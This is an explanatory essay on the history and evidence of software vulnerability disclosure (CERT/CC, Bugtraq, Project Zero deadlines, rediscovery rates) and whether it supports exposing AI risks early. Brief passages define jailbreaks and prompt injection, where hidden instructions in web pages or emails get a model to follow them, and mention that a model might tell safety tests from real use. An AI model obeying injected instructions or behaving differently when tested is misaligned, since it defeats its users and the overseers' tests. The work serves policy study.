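# Software vulnerability disclosure as a precedent for exposing AI risks early

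## How software flaws are disclosed, and the claim about AI drawn from it

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids, such as handing over stored passwords or running an intruder's program. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about such a flaw, whether the company that can repair it, the people who rely on the system, or everyone at once. Security researchers have argued since at least the early 1990s over whom to tell, how much and when, because the same description helps an administrator protect a machine and helps an intruder break into it. They still argue over the details, but most now accept the general view that letting outsiders examine a system usually protects it better than hiding how it works, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) calls security by transparency.

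Since 2019, some AI developers and researchers have argued that publishing software flaws pushed companies to fix them, and that seeing early what AI models can do and how they fail should likewise push people to prepare. *Exposure hardening* is the claim that letting a risk become visible early strengthens defenses against it. Whether the record of computer security supports this claim depends on what happens between the day someone finds a flaw and the day users are safe from it.

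### From discovery to installed patch

In October 2001 a research group at the University of Oulu in Finland found flaws in the code that many products used to handle SNMP, a protocol for managing routers and other network equipment. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described the episode the following spring in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. The group decided against *full disclosure*, which means publishing the details at once whether or not a patch exists, because the problem was so large. The faulty code was in the products of a great many *vendors*, the companies or projects that maintain a piece of software and can repair it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearinghouse at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US government, took on the work of getting them all to fix it.

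When CERT/CC receives such a report, its staff try to contact the vendor and plan a publication date, typically 45 days after the first contact attempt. If the vendor replies, the staff help it develop and test a *patch*, a change to the system that removes the vulnerability, and help notify other companies that build on the same code. The *embargo* is the period in which the vendor knows of the flaw and the public does not. Telling the vendor first and publishing after a patch or a fixed deadline is called *coordinated disclosure*, or *responsible disclosure* in older texts.

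An embargo protects users only while nobody hostile knows about the flaw. Someone else may find it independently, which security researchers call *rediscovery*, and may write an *exploit*, a working method or program that uses the flaw. If attackers use the flaw before a patch exists, it is a *zero-day*. Once the embargo ends, the flaw normally gets an entry in *CVE*, the common international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The embargo on the Oulu flaws ended in February 2002. Most machines are still open to attack when an embargo ends because their owners have not yet installed the patch. The time between a patch's release and its installation by users is the *patch gap*.

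A few months before the SNMP affair became public, Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, described this sequence as a curve of danger over time and called the area under it the window of exposure. The danger is slight while nobody knows of the flaw. It rises when someone finds the flaw, again as word spreads, and again when somebody announces it. It climbs most steeply when someone writes an automatic tool, because people with no skill can then carry out the attack, and copies of the tool cost nothing. A patch reduces the danger, but never to zero, because many machines stay unpatched. Everyone in the disclosure debate wants the area under the curve to be small. Defenders of secrecy try to keep the curve low by limiting who knows of the flaw, while defenders of publication accept a higher curve because they expect the vendor to patch sooner.

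### Bugtraq, 45 days and 90 days

After its founding in 1988, CERT/CC verified the flaws people reported to it, alerted the vendors and published nothing until a fix was available. By Schneier's account, this removed any urgency for vendors to fix flaws. They left many unfixed for years, and some threatened researchers who wanted to publish. Schneier is a partisan in this debate, but others shared his complaint. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started the mailing list Bugtraq because he was dissatisfied with CERT/CC and similar bodies. Its policy was to publish vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. Elias Levy, whose company later ran the list, summed up its principle in a remark that InternetNews reprinted: "what the hackers know the public should know, too."

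In October 2000, CERT/CC moved closer to Bugtraq's approach to disclosure. Shawn Hernan, who led its vulnerability handling team, announced the new policy on Bugtraq. Under the policy, set out in Hernan (2000), *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC would publish every reported vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch was available. It kept some discretion for flaws that attackers were already using, for especially serious or trivial threats, and for repairs that required changes to an established standard. It still refused to publish exploits, Government Technology reported. The embargo on the Oulu flaws lasted about four months, which gives an idea of how long CERT/CC could delay publication when many vendors had to act together.

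The best-known deadline today is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero gives vendors to patch a flaw. The team looks for flaws in popular products, including those of Google's competitors. Its *90+30 policy* added a month for users to install the patch. If a vendor patched on day 47, the team published the details on day 77. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, the team published that day, unless the vendor could promise one within another two weeks. Vendors had seven days to patch a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. The team followed this policy from 2021 until November 2026, when it dropped the extra month and announced a schedule for shortening the 90 days, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

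### Three positions and what each assumes

Schneier is the most prominent defender of full disclosure, and his case is mostly about incentives. A flaw harms the user far more than the company that sold the software, so the company has little reason to spend money on a flaw that nobody has heard of. Publicity makes the flaw a problem for the company too. By his account, before publication became normal, researchers reported flaws privately and vendors ignored them. Researchers then announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, and vendors called the flaws theoretical. Vendors started fixing flaws only when researchers published everything, including code that demonstrated the attack. Running that code against the patched system is also a way to verify that the patch works.

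In 2007 Schneier argued that the case for keeping software flaws secret rests on two false assumptions: that attackers cannot find the flaws themselves, and that companies will spend time and money fixing flaws that remain secret. He considers a head start for vendors a good idea, but thinks it works only because the researcher can credibly threaten to publish everything if the vendor stalls.

Schneier's position is also more qualified than the name "full disclosure" suggests. In the 2001 essay, he wanted researchers to warn the vendor a few weeks ahead and then publish on the promised day. He thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use attack tools. He also opposed publishing vulnerabilities in critical systems "that cannot be easily fixed" and whose exploitation would cause serious harm, such as those in air traffic control. This last exception matters a great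 deal for AI because it excludes flaws that publication cannot get fixed quickly.

CERT/CC defends coordinated disclosure on more practical grounds. In the questions and answers attached to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it says that 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organization, that a shorter one would not realistically help, and that announcing a flaw "gratuitously" when nobody seems to be exploiting it may not serve public safety. It also says it will not keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, because researchers who see no responsible channel for disclosure tend to publish on their own, often with working exploits, to force the vendor to act.

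For this compromise to protect users, attackers must mostly fail to find the flaw during the embargo, and vendors must be able to finish a patch in that time. The security analyst Himanshu Anand, whose views appear in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, identifies four assumptions behind the 90-day version: the person who reports the bug is probably the only one who has found it, anyone else will take a while to find it, the vendor has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a published patch into an exploit. Anand thinks language models have invalidated all four.

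The best-known argument for restricting details is *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), by Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center. It appeared in October 2001, after a year in which five computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had caused damage around the world. Culp blamed the practice of publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. Such instructions were in wide circulation for the flaws that all five worms used, and the worms' makers had copied the published techniques, in some cases down to the file names and the exploit code. Culp wanted researchers to work with the vendor and, once the patch was ready, to publish which products had the flaw, what an attacker could do with it and how to protect against it. He argued that administrators don't need to know how an exploit works, just as a person with a headache doesn't need to know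 how to cause one.

Richard Clarke, President George W. Bush's adviser on cyberspace security, took a similar position at the Black Hat security conference in July 2002. InternetNews reported that he wanted researchers to go first to the vendor, then to the government if the vendor took no action, and to the public only after the vendor had distributed a patch. Richard Smith, a security researcher, told the outlet that this would work in a perfect world, but that it was often hard to find the right person at a company, and the company might not respond even then.

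Culp and Clarke assume that most attackers depend on what others publish, and that vendors will write patches without a public deadline. Culp's evidence bears on the first assumption but does not settle it. The worm writers copied published code, but this does not show how many would have managed without it. Culp himself conceded that some of them were "quite smart" and that restraint would only raise the bar. He also observed that vendors had delivered the patches long before the worms struck, in some cases a year before. He used this to show that publication fails to make users defend themselves, but it shows equally well that a vendor can do all that Culp asked and still leave its customers exposed.

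The dispute is narrower than the slogans of 2001 suggest. All these people would tell the vendor first. They disagree about how much detail to publish and what to do when the vendor has no patch. Those choices depend on how quickly vendors work and how often attackers find the same flaw, but Schneier and Culp argued from cases and experience and offered no counts.

### Exposure hardening at its strongest

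The argument for AI begins with Schneier's reply to Culp, who had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, that there actually was a fire. Hall and colleagues generalize this point, arguing that a vulnerability is a flaw in the system and exists whether or not anyone has described an attack on it. They trace the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They grant that hiding the design of an already well-protected system makes an attacker's job a little harder. But they object to relying on secrecy, because designers who do so miss outside criticism that would have improved the design. They think this lesson extends beyond security to transparency in AI generally.

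If an AI model can help someone write malicious software, or ignores its instructions in certain circumstances, it does so whether or not anybody has demonstrated it. Secrecy mostly keeps this knowledge from people who would act on it. Researchers who want evaluations of language models published identify developers and governments among those people. A developer that underestimates its own model will spend too little on guarding it, since the case for strong security depends on how much harm a thief could do with the model. Even a cautious developer may trust its safety tests too much if it wrongly believes that the model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments respond largely to what AI systems can do, and they cannot respond to abilities they have not heard of. Open reporting of failures also puts pressure on developers to adopt better practices, much as Bugtraq put pressure on vendors.

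One objection is that publishing information about what models can do speeds up AI development by showing investors and engineers where the gains are. Proponents reply that the people who build the models already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. They also argue that if easy improvements go unused, somebody will eventually make them all at once, and that it would be better for these improvements to arrive early, while models are weak, than in a rush later, when models are stronger and a day of preparation matters more. These are judgements, and proponents present them as such. The argument concerns information about models, not access to them.

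OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has also argued for access. It favors releasing a series of gradually stronger systems rather than building a very powerful one in private, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Each release gives people and institutions time to adjust, and shows the company kinds of misuse that it had not foreseen in the laboratory. This adds a reason for early release that the software debate lacked. AI models grow more capable, whereas a software flaw is about as dangerous this year as next, so learning a lesson from an early model does less harm than learning the same lesson from a later one. This is probably the strongest argument for exposure hardening, and it draws little on computer security.

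In February 2019, OpenAI made an early attempt to apply disclosure norms to a model. It held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model that could produce plausible text, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It then released them in stages, ending with the largest in November. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, record that OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase taken from computer security.

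Critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 also drew their arguments from software security. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model for generating disinformation, and published the code for building it. They argued that malicious actors could make their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the attack. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticized OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. When he later published his own team's model, he accepted that they were, but argued that the danger was a reason for openness, as in information security research. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

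Security researchers who practise responsible disclosure tell the vendor about a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor uses the delay to write a patch. GPT-2 had no equivalent of the vendor. Delaying its release gave time to people who might study the model or build detectors for machine-written text, but no one could have removed its ability to write fake reviews without making it worse at writing. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers had adopted conclusions from software security along with its vocabulary, and that openness probably brings less security in AI than in software.

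### A bug, a model flaw and a capability

Arguments for exposing AI risks often run together three things that differ in who can repair them.

A bug in ordinary software is the same kind of problem whether a person or an AI system finds it, because the vendor can write a patch that removes it. The security record therefore applies directly, although the speed and volume of discovery have changed. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) is a policy for such cases. The company's systems had found zero-days in other people's software, and it undertook to report these flaws privately first, with no fixed deadline by default.

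A flaw in an AI model is a way of making the model itself misbehave. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system then follows them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw more broadly, as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of a system, which includes failures with no attacker. The model's developer corresponds to the software vendor, but one flaw may affect many developers' models at once, and it is an open question whether retraining or filtering a model removes a flaw as a patch removes a bug. A developer that has released an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall the copies.

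A dangerous capability is something a model does well for its user, such as writing persuasive lies or finding holes in software. The model is working as its makers intended, and the weakness is in the people and institutions the capability is used against. Defenders can prepare during the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability first appearing in a few leading models and becoming widely available, but they have no patch to wait for. The GPT-2 release involved this kind of risk.

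In April 2026, a team named Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system. The Decoder reported that the team had found it with a one-hour AI scan. Linux's developers can patch Copy Fail, but they can't change the fact that a one-hour scan can now find flaws like it.

### Six steps from exposure to hardening

In its handbook, the *CERT Guide to CVD*, CERT/CC treats disclosure as a way to get through several separate jobs: finding the vulnerability, patching it, distributing the patch and deploying it. Weld Pond, the pseudonym of a member of the hacker group L0pht, set out a similar life cycle, which ends with the user installing the patch. He had seen Microsoft and Lotus produce fixes within two weeks, and he still described the Internet as "riddled with security problems". Quick vendors were evidently not enough. Exposure hardening needs every link in the chain to hold,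 along with a few that these lists leave out:

1. Someone finds the flaw. In software this may be a researcher, a criminal or, increasingly, an AI system.
2. Defenders learn of it no later than attackers. Culp feared that publication reverses the order, and Schneier replied that attackers often know first anyway.
3. Someone has a reason to fix it. Schneier's case for full disclosure rests mainly on this step, and so does the deadline in every coordinated policy.
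4. A fix exists. Software people can usually take this for granted, and so the debates of 2001 and 2002 hardly touch on it, apart from Schneier's exception for systems that are hard to repair. With a flaw in a model it is in doubt, and with a dangerous capability there may be nothing to fix.
5. The fix reaches users. The worms of 2001 succeeded because this step had failed, months after vendors had done their part.
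6. Fewer flaws remain. A patch removes one vulnerability, and the system is harder to attack only if finding and fixing outpace the arrival of new ones. Schneier himself doubted that they would: he wrote in 2001 that each new version of Microsoft's operating system had contained more vulnerabilities than the last, and that he did not expect the trend to reverse soon.

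## Whether the threat of publication makes vendors fix flaws faster

In 2001 Schneier and Culp had only individual cases as evidence of how vendors respond to publicity. Over the following decade, researchers, several of them at Carnegie Mellon University, which houses CERT/CC, modeled vendors' choices about fixing flaws and measured how long the fixes took.

### What a vendor gains by waiting

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, treat the vendor as a company that chooses the day on which to release its patch. Waiting saves money, because a rushed patch pulls engineers off other work. Waiting also gives attackers more time to harm the vendor's customers, and some of that harm comes back to the vendor as lost sales and a worse reputation. The vendor picks the day *t* that makes this sum smallest:

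vendor's cost = C(t) + λ × L(t)

C(t) is the cost of developing a patch by day *t*, and it falls as *t* grows. L(t) is customers' total losses from attacks before the patch appears, and it rises as *t* grows. The vendor bears a share λ (lambda) of those losses, where λ is between 0 and 1. The vendor's best day to release the patch is when waiting another day would save as much in development costs as it would add to the vendor's share of the losses.

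Publishing a flaw tells more attackers about it, so customers lose more each day and the vendor's best day to release a fix comes sooner. Publication may also raise λ, the share of those losses the vendor bears, because customers who know about a flaw can blame the company for it. Schneier thought publicity worked this way. Customers gain if the vendor hurries because they now hold it responsible, but if it hurries only because more of them are under attack, the faster fix comes with more attacks. If λ is zero, the vendor has no reason to hurry, however much its customers suffer.

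### Patch times before and after publication

Arora and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that a vendor who had not yet patched a flaw was about 2.5 times as likely to do so on any given day once the flaw was public. If vendors had a steady 1% chance of patching each day, half of them would have patched after 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half would have patched after 28 days. Real patch rates are not steady, so these figures show only the rough scale of the effect.

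Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones, and open-source projects patched sooner than closed-source companies. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. This suggests that it matters who publishes a flaw, perhaps because a CERT/CC announcement reached many more customers than a mailing list post.

The estimate has limits. The data are more than twenty years old and predate Project Zero. Arora and colleagues measured when patches were released, not when they were installed. The most serious problem is that the flaws were not published at random. CERT/CC agreed publication dates with vendors, so some patches released just after publication may already have been finished, which would exaggerate the effect. Researchers who published because a vendor had ignored them would have made the effect look smaller, since the slowest vendors would then have had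 the most public flaws. Arora and colleagues found consistent results in another public data set, but those flaws weren't published at random either.

Derek Jones's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016) plots the share of flaws that still had no patch after a given number of days. The data, made available by Arora and colleagues, covers flaws from 2001 to 2003 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Public flaws stayed unpatched longer than those only the vendor knew about, the reverse of what Schneier would predict.

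Jones's explanation is that researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fixed those flaws first. Private reports would then look effective because they covered more of the dangerous flaws. He tested this with a regression that controlled for severity, year, and whether the vendor was small or an open-source project. He concluded that patches for privately disclosed flaws took 35% longer, and a revised model put the figure at 63%. The gap was about 90% for flaws with low severity scores and 13% for those with high scores, which makes sense if vendors hurry to fix dangerous flaws whether or not they are public.

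Jones's conclusion fits the Arora result, but his published numbers do not clearly support it. In his type of regression, a positive coefficient means a higher patch rate and therefore an earlier patch. He describes his variable as 1 for private disclosure, and its average effect is positive. Either he described the variable the wrong way round, or the regression agrees with the raw curves that privately disclosed flaws were patched sooner. The effect also varies by year. For a flaw of average severity, his coefficients multiply the patch rate by about 2.8 in 2001, 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003, so the direction reverses within the period whichever way he coded the variable. Jones himself calls the quality of the model very poor, and he calculated no confidence bounds, so his 35% figure adds little to the case that publication speeds up patches. His warning about the raw curves is still useful,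 because anyone who compares public with secret flaws is partly comparing minor with severe ones.

### How long the vendor should have

Publication may make a vendor patch sooner and still leave its customers worse off, since attackers also read the announcement. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) asked how long a body such as CERT/CC should keep a flaw secret to minimize the total cost to society. In their model, a planner announces the length of this "protected period", and the vendor then chooses when to patch. The planner counts all of the customers' losses but the vendor counts only its share, so without a disclosure deadline the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society. The planner therefore shortens the protected period to make the vendor patch sooner. Sometimes the vendor then releases the patch on the day of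 disclosure, so the flaw is never public without a patch.

In one version of the model, the vendor also chooses how good a patch to make, and a longer protected period does not always produce a better one. In another version, some users can protect themselves without a patch once they know of the flaw, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. Their ability to do so gives the planner more reason to publish early, but it can also raise the total cost because it leaves the other users worse off.

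An example with invented numbers shows how the protected period works. Suppose a patch on day *t* costs the vendor 1600/t to develop, so it costs 40 on day 40 and 16 on day 100. Users lose 0.16 a day while the flaw is secret, because an attacker may have found it independently, and 1 a day once it is public. The vendor bears all of these losses, so λ is 1.

On day t, delaying the patch by another day saves the vendor about 1600/t² in development costs. The vendor patches when that saving falls to the cost of leaving the flaw unpatched for another day. If the flaw stays secret, that cost is 0.16, so the vendor patches on day 100. If the flaw is public from the start, the cost is 1, so the vendor patches on day 40.

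| Disclosure rule | Day of the patch | Development cost | User losses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret until the patch | 100 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Public at once | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Public after 40 days | 40 | 40 | 6.4 | 46.4 |
| Public after 30 days | 40 (deadline missed) | 40 | 14.8 | 54.8 |

Instant disclosure brings the patch forward by 60 days but makes users' losses two and a half times as large. Evidence that disclosure speeds up patching is therefore not evidence that it reduces harm. With a 40-day deadline, users get the patch just as early and lose 6.4, because the vendor patches in time to avoid publication and the flaw stays secret for the whole 40 days.

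The 30-day deadline does worse because the vendor misses it. Finishing ten days sooner would add 13.3 to development costs and save only 10 in losses, so the vendor lets the flaw become public and patches it on day 40. In this example no deadline can produce a patch before day 40, because the vendor would take that long even if everyone already knew about the flaw. A deadline shorter than 40 days only adds days on which the flaw is public and unpatched.

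Secrecy has the lowest sum in the table because this vendor pays for every loss its users suffer and so already has the right incentive. The result therefore doesn't settle the matter in Culp's favor. If the vendor instead bears a quarter of the losses, it patches on day 200 under secrecy, and users lose 32. A 100-day deadline moves the patch to day 100 and halves users' losses to 16. The sum is then 32, the same as for secrecy in the table and the lowest that any rule can achieve with these costs. But the 40-day deadline, which served users well before, now hurts them. The vendor ignores it and patches on day 80, after 40 days of publicity, and users lose 46.4, more than under secrecy.

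The right deadline depends on how much of the harm the vendor bears and how expensive the patch is, and a researcher who reports a flaw usually knows neither. CERT/CC and Project Zero nonetheless set standard deadlines for all vendors. Whether these deadlines are too short, too long or about right depends on how often vendors meet them.

### How often vendors meet deadlines

The Zero Day Initiative, a program that pays researchers for flaws and reports them to vendors, originally kept every flaw secret until the vendor had patched it. In August 2010 it set a six-month deadline. Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet* (2010) reported that the program had 31 high-risk flaws on its docket and complained that some vendors had grown too comfortable with its open-ended promise. Google had just announced a 60-day deadline. The Zero Day Initiative later cut its deadline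 to 120 days, arguing that shorter deadlines make vendors more responsive, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*.

Some researchers doubted that the evidence justified disclosure deadlines. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) examined the new policies of Google, the Zero Day Initiative and the security company Rapid7, which gave vendors between 45 and 182 days before publication. In a thesis on the same policies, Wright found no evidence that periods under six months were effective. This does not show that shorter periods fail, and several years of deadlines have since produced more data.

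Most of those data come from Project Zero. Google (2015) reported that vendors had patched 85% of the team's first 154 fixed bugs within 90 days. Among the 73 bugs filed and fixed after 1 October 2014, the share was 95%. Google took this as a sign that deadlines were working. But the second figure makes vendors look faster than they were. It dates from February 2015, about four and a half months after the starting date, so a bug filed in December could not yet have missed its deadline. It also excludes bugs that vendors had not yet fixed.

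Project Zero's longer record is better evidence. In a tally updated in July 2025, Google Project Zero (2019) counted 2,131 reports under its 90-day deadline, 95 of which it published before users had a patch. Of the 1,927 reports since February 2015, when the team began offering a two-week extension, vendors patched 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the remaining 60 unpatched, so vendors met the deadline, with its extension, in 96.9% of cases.

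Subtracting the later reports from the total leaves 204 from before the extension, and the team published 35 of those (17%) unpatched. Since then, 15% of reports have gone past 90 days, and vendors patched most of those in the extra two weeks. The extension therefore accounts for most of the fall in unpatched disclosures from 17% to 3%. Vendors do not seem to have become much better at finishing within 90 days over the decade, though they may have been as quick as they could be from the start.

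The number of flaws vendors fixed in the extra 14 days suggests that they were working toward the deadline. If they had patched at a steady rate that fixed 85% of reported flaws in 90 days, they would have fixed about a quarter of the rest in the next 14, but they fixed four fifths. Patching rates need not be steady, so this is only a hint, but it is what the model predicts for vendors who save money by waiting and want to avoid publicity.

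Project Zero's percentages count only flaws that are still open or that the vendor has fixed. They leave out flaws that the vendor refuses to fix, whose details the team publishes with the status "WontFix". *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a survey of how language models are changing vulnerability research, gives a count that includes these refusals. By February 2022, vendors had fixed 351 (93%) of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021.

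It is harder to know what the same vendors would have done without a deadline. Google Project Zero says its researchers had reported flaws without deadlines for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. It also says that one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and that another doubled the regularity of its security updates. But Project Zero is an interested party that picked its own examples, and other things changed over those years. Vendors may also be responding to more than the deadline. Project Zero's reports contain detailed technical descriptions, its researchers often suggest a patch, and a company that misses the deadline can expect news coverage. An unknown researcher who set the same 90-day deadline might get a different response.

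The Zero Day Initiative offers a comparison because it takes in reports of flaws from many researchers. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories. For the cases that were fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, so vendors given 120 days typically used most of them. Some vendors go much faster than any common deadline requires. For Google's Chrome browser, the median time to fix a flaw reported from outside was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 44 days in 2025.

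Lbath and colleagues conclude that vendors have kept meeting the 120-day deadline, but a median cannot establish this. If the median is 119 days, almost half of the cases may have taken more than 120, and the sample leaves out flaws without a fix. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, which is past the deadline and the highest in the series. That quarter covers six weeks and only 28 cases, so the high median may be noise.

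Deadlines may also speed up some fixes by delaying others. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over reports without deadlines. It proposes that more researchers set deadlines, so that vendors rank flaws by the harm they could do and hire enough people to fix the important ones in time. This works only if vendors add staff. If the same number of engineers face more deadlines, flaws reported without a deadline will wait longer, and records of deadlines met will not show that delay.

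Google Project Zero extended the deadline itself in 10 of 2,103 cases. One involved Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which the team kept secret for 216 days. Project Zero acknowledges that old designs can make timely repair "incredibly challenging" for hardware makers, but it gives them the same 90 days as other vendors unless it makes an exception.

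## Who else finds the flaw, and what attackers do once it is public

In the invented example of the 40-day deadline, users lost 0.16 a day while the flaw was secret and 1 a day once it was public. Researchers have tried to measure what these numbers represent, which is how often somebody else finds a secret flaw and how much attacks increase after publication. The 90-day deadline is based on the belief that few secret flaws are found by anyone else. In November 2026 Google's Project Zero and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, both announced that they no longer held this belief.

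### Counting second finders

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the bug records of four pieces of software for flaws that two parties had reported independently. They kept only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, where they also included medium ones.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
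|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures, from October 2017, replaced a rate of 15 to 20% a year that the same researchers had published in July. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* compared the July rate with an earlier estimate of about 6%. The July version had relied on the label "duplicate" in Chrome's bug database. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explains that Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and that others were repeat reports from one person. The researchers then checked the Chrome records by hand. The revision cut the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three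 percentage points each, and 12.7% is the better figure.

Even the corrected count probably misses some second finders. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the same flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived before the patch. Some projects also keep poor records. Two teams independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. The largest gap is that people who look for flaws to exploit do not report them.

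In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days. These flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after someone first found them, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Have A Lifespan of Almost Seven Years*. On average, other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days.

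Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the two studies to differences in data and method. The flaws probably differ too. Many bug hunters search Chrome and Android with similar tools, and some of the flaws they find are easy to spot. Someone who collects zero-days wants flaws that will stay usable, which are likely to be obscure.

Neither study directly measures the chance that an attacker finds a flaw a researcher has just reported, which is what an embargo depends on. *Taking Stock* covers reported flaws but counts honest second finders rather than attackers. The RAND study covers flaws that were deliberately kept secret and counts how often they became public. A tiny sample from a real attacker's stock comes from 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. Of five serious flaws in the leak, attackers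 had already used one and its vendor had patched it. Herr and colleagues warn against reading this as a 20% rate, since nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it held.

### What the rates imply for an embargo

A yearly rate *p* can be converted into a risk over an embargo of *T* days by assuming that a second finder is equally likely to turn up on any day:

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/365)

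Here 1 − p is the chance that nobody else finds the flaw in a year, and the exponent scales this chance to the length of the embargo. If p is 20%, the chance that nobody else finds the flaw in 90 days is 0.8 to the power 0.247, or 0.946, so the risk that someone does is about 5%.

| Yearly rate | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (RAND) | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
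| 20% (top of the July 2017 range) | 5.4% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 90% (assumed, for comparison) | 43% | 32% | 17% |

At 2017 rediscovery rates, a 90-day embargo looks fairly safe, and shortening it removes only a small risk. If rediscovery became so common that someone else found nine flaws in ten within a year, almost half would be found again before a 90-day embargo ended. Nobody has measured a 90% rate, and the figure only illustrates how far rediscovery would have to rise before the length of the embargo mattered a great deal.

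The formula assumes that a second finder is equally likely to appear on any day, which does not fit the data well. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month and 10.2% within a year. Given 10.2% a year, the formula predicts under 1% for the first month. It also predicts that shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 removes about two thirds of the risk. Chrome's record suggests a reduction of a third at most, because two thirds of the second finders had already reported the flaw by day 30. Some of this early clustering occurs because second finders are counted only until the patch, so reports that would have come later are missing. RAND's figures show fewer early rediscoveries than the formula predicts, with less than 1% over 90 days compared with 1.5%.

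### Attacks before and after publication

Some attackers exploit a flaw long before anyone discloses it. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers for malicious programs that had used a flaw before its disclosure. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times.

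This result partly supports both Schneier and Culp. As Schneier maintained, attackers knew of the flaws first, and they had used them for far longer than any standard embargo. But these attackers were few, or attacked sparingly, and most attacks came from people who acted only after the flaw was public, as Culp maintained. The study does not show how often embargoes fail, because Bilge and Dumitraș looked only at flaws that attackers used.

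Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure, but attacks also became more frequent before declining over time. In 2006, Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang examined the effects of publication and patching separately. When a vendor patched a flaw that was not yet public, attacks jumped and then gradually fell. A patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new.

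Project Zero's old policy took some account of this. Tim Willis (2021), who set it out, thought that publishing technical details helped defenders more than attackers, but he had heard from people who worried about "opportunistic" attacks soon after publication. The policy gave users an extra month before the details were published, which helped only if attackers needed those details, or at least needed time to work out from the patch what the vendor had fixed.

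### Eleven reporters and a broken embargo

In April 2026 Himanshu Anand reported a critical flaw in an online store and learned that ten people had reported it before him, all within six weeks. According to The Decoder, he asked how many others had found it and kept quiet, if that many honest researchers had found it. At that pace, someone new was finding the flaw about every four days, so neither a 90-day nor a 30-day embargo would have kept it secret.

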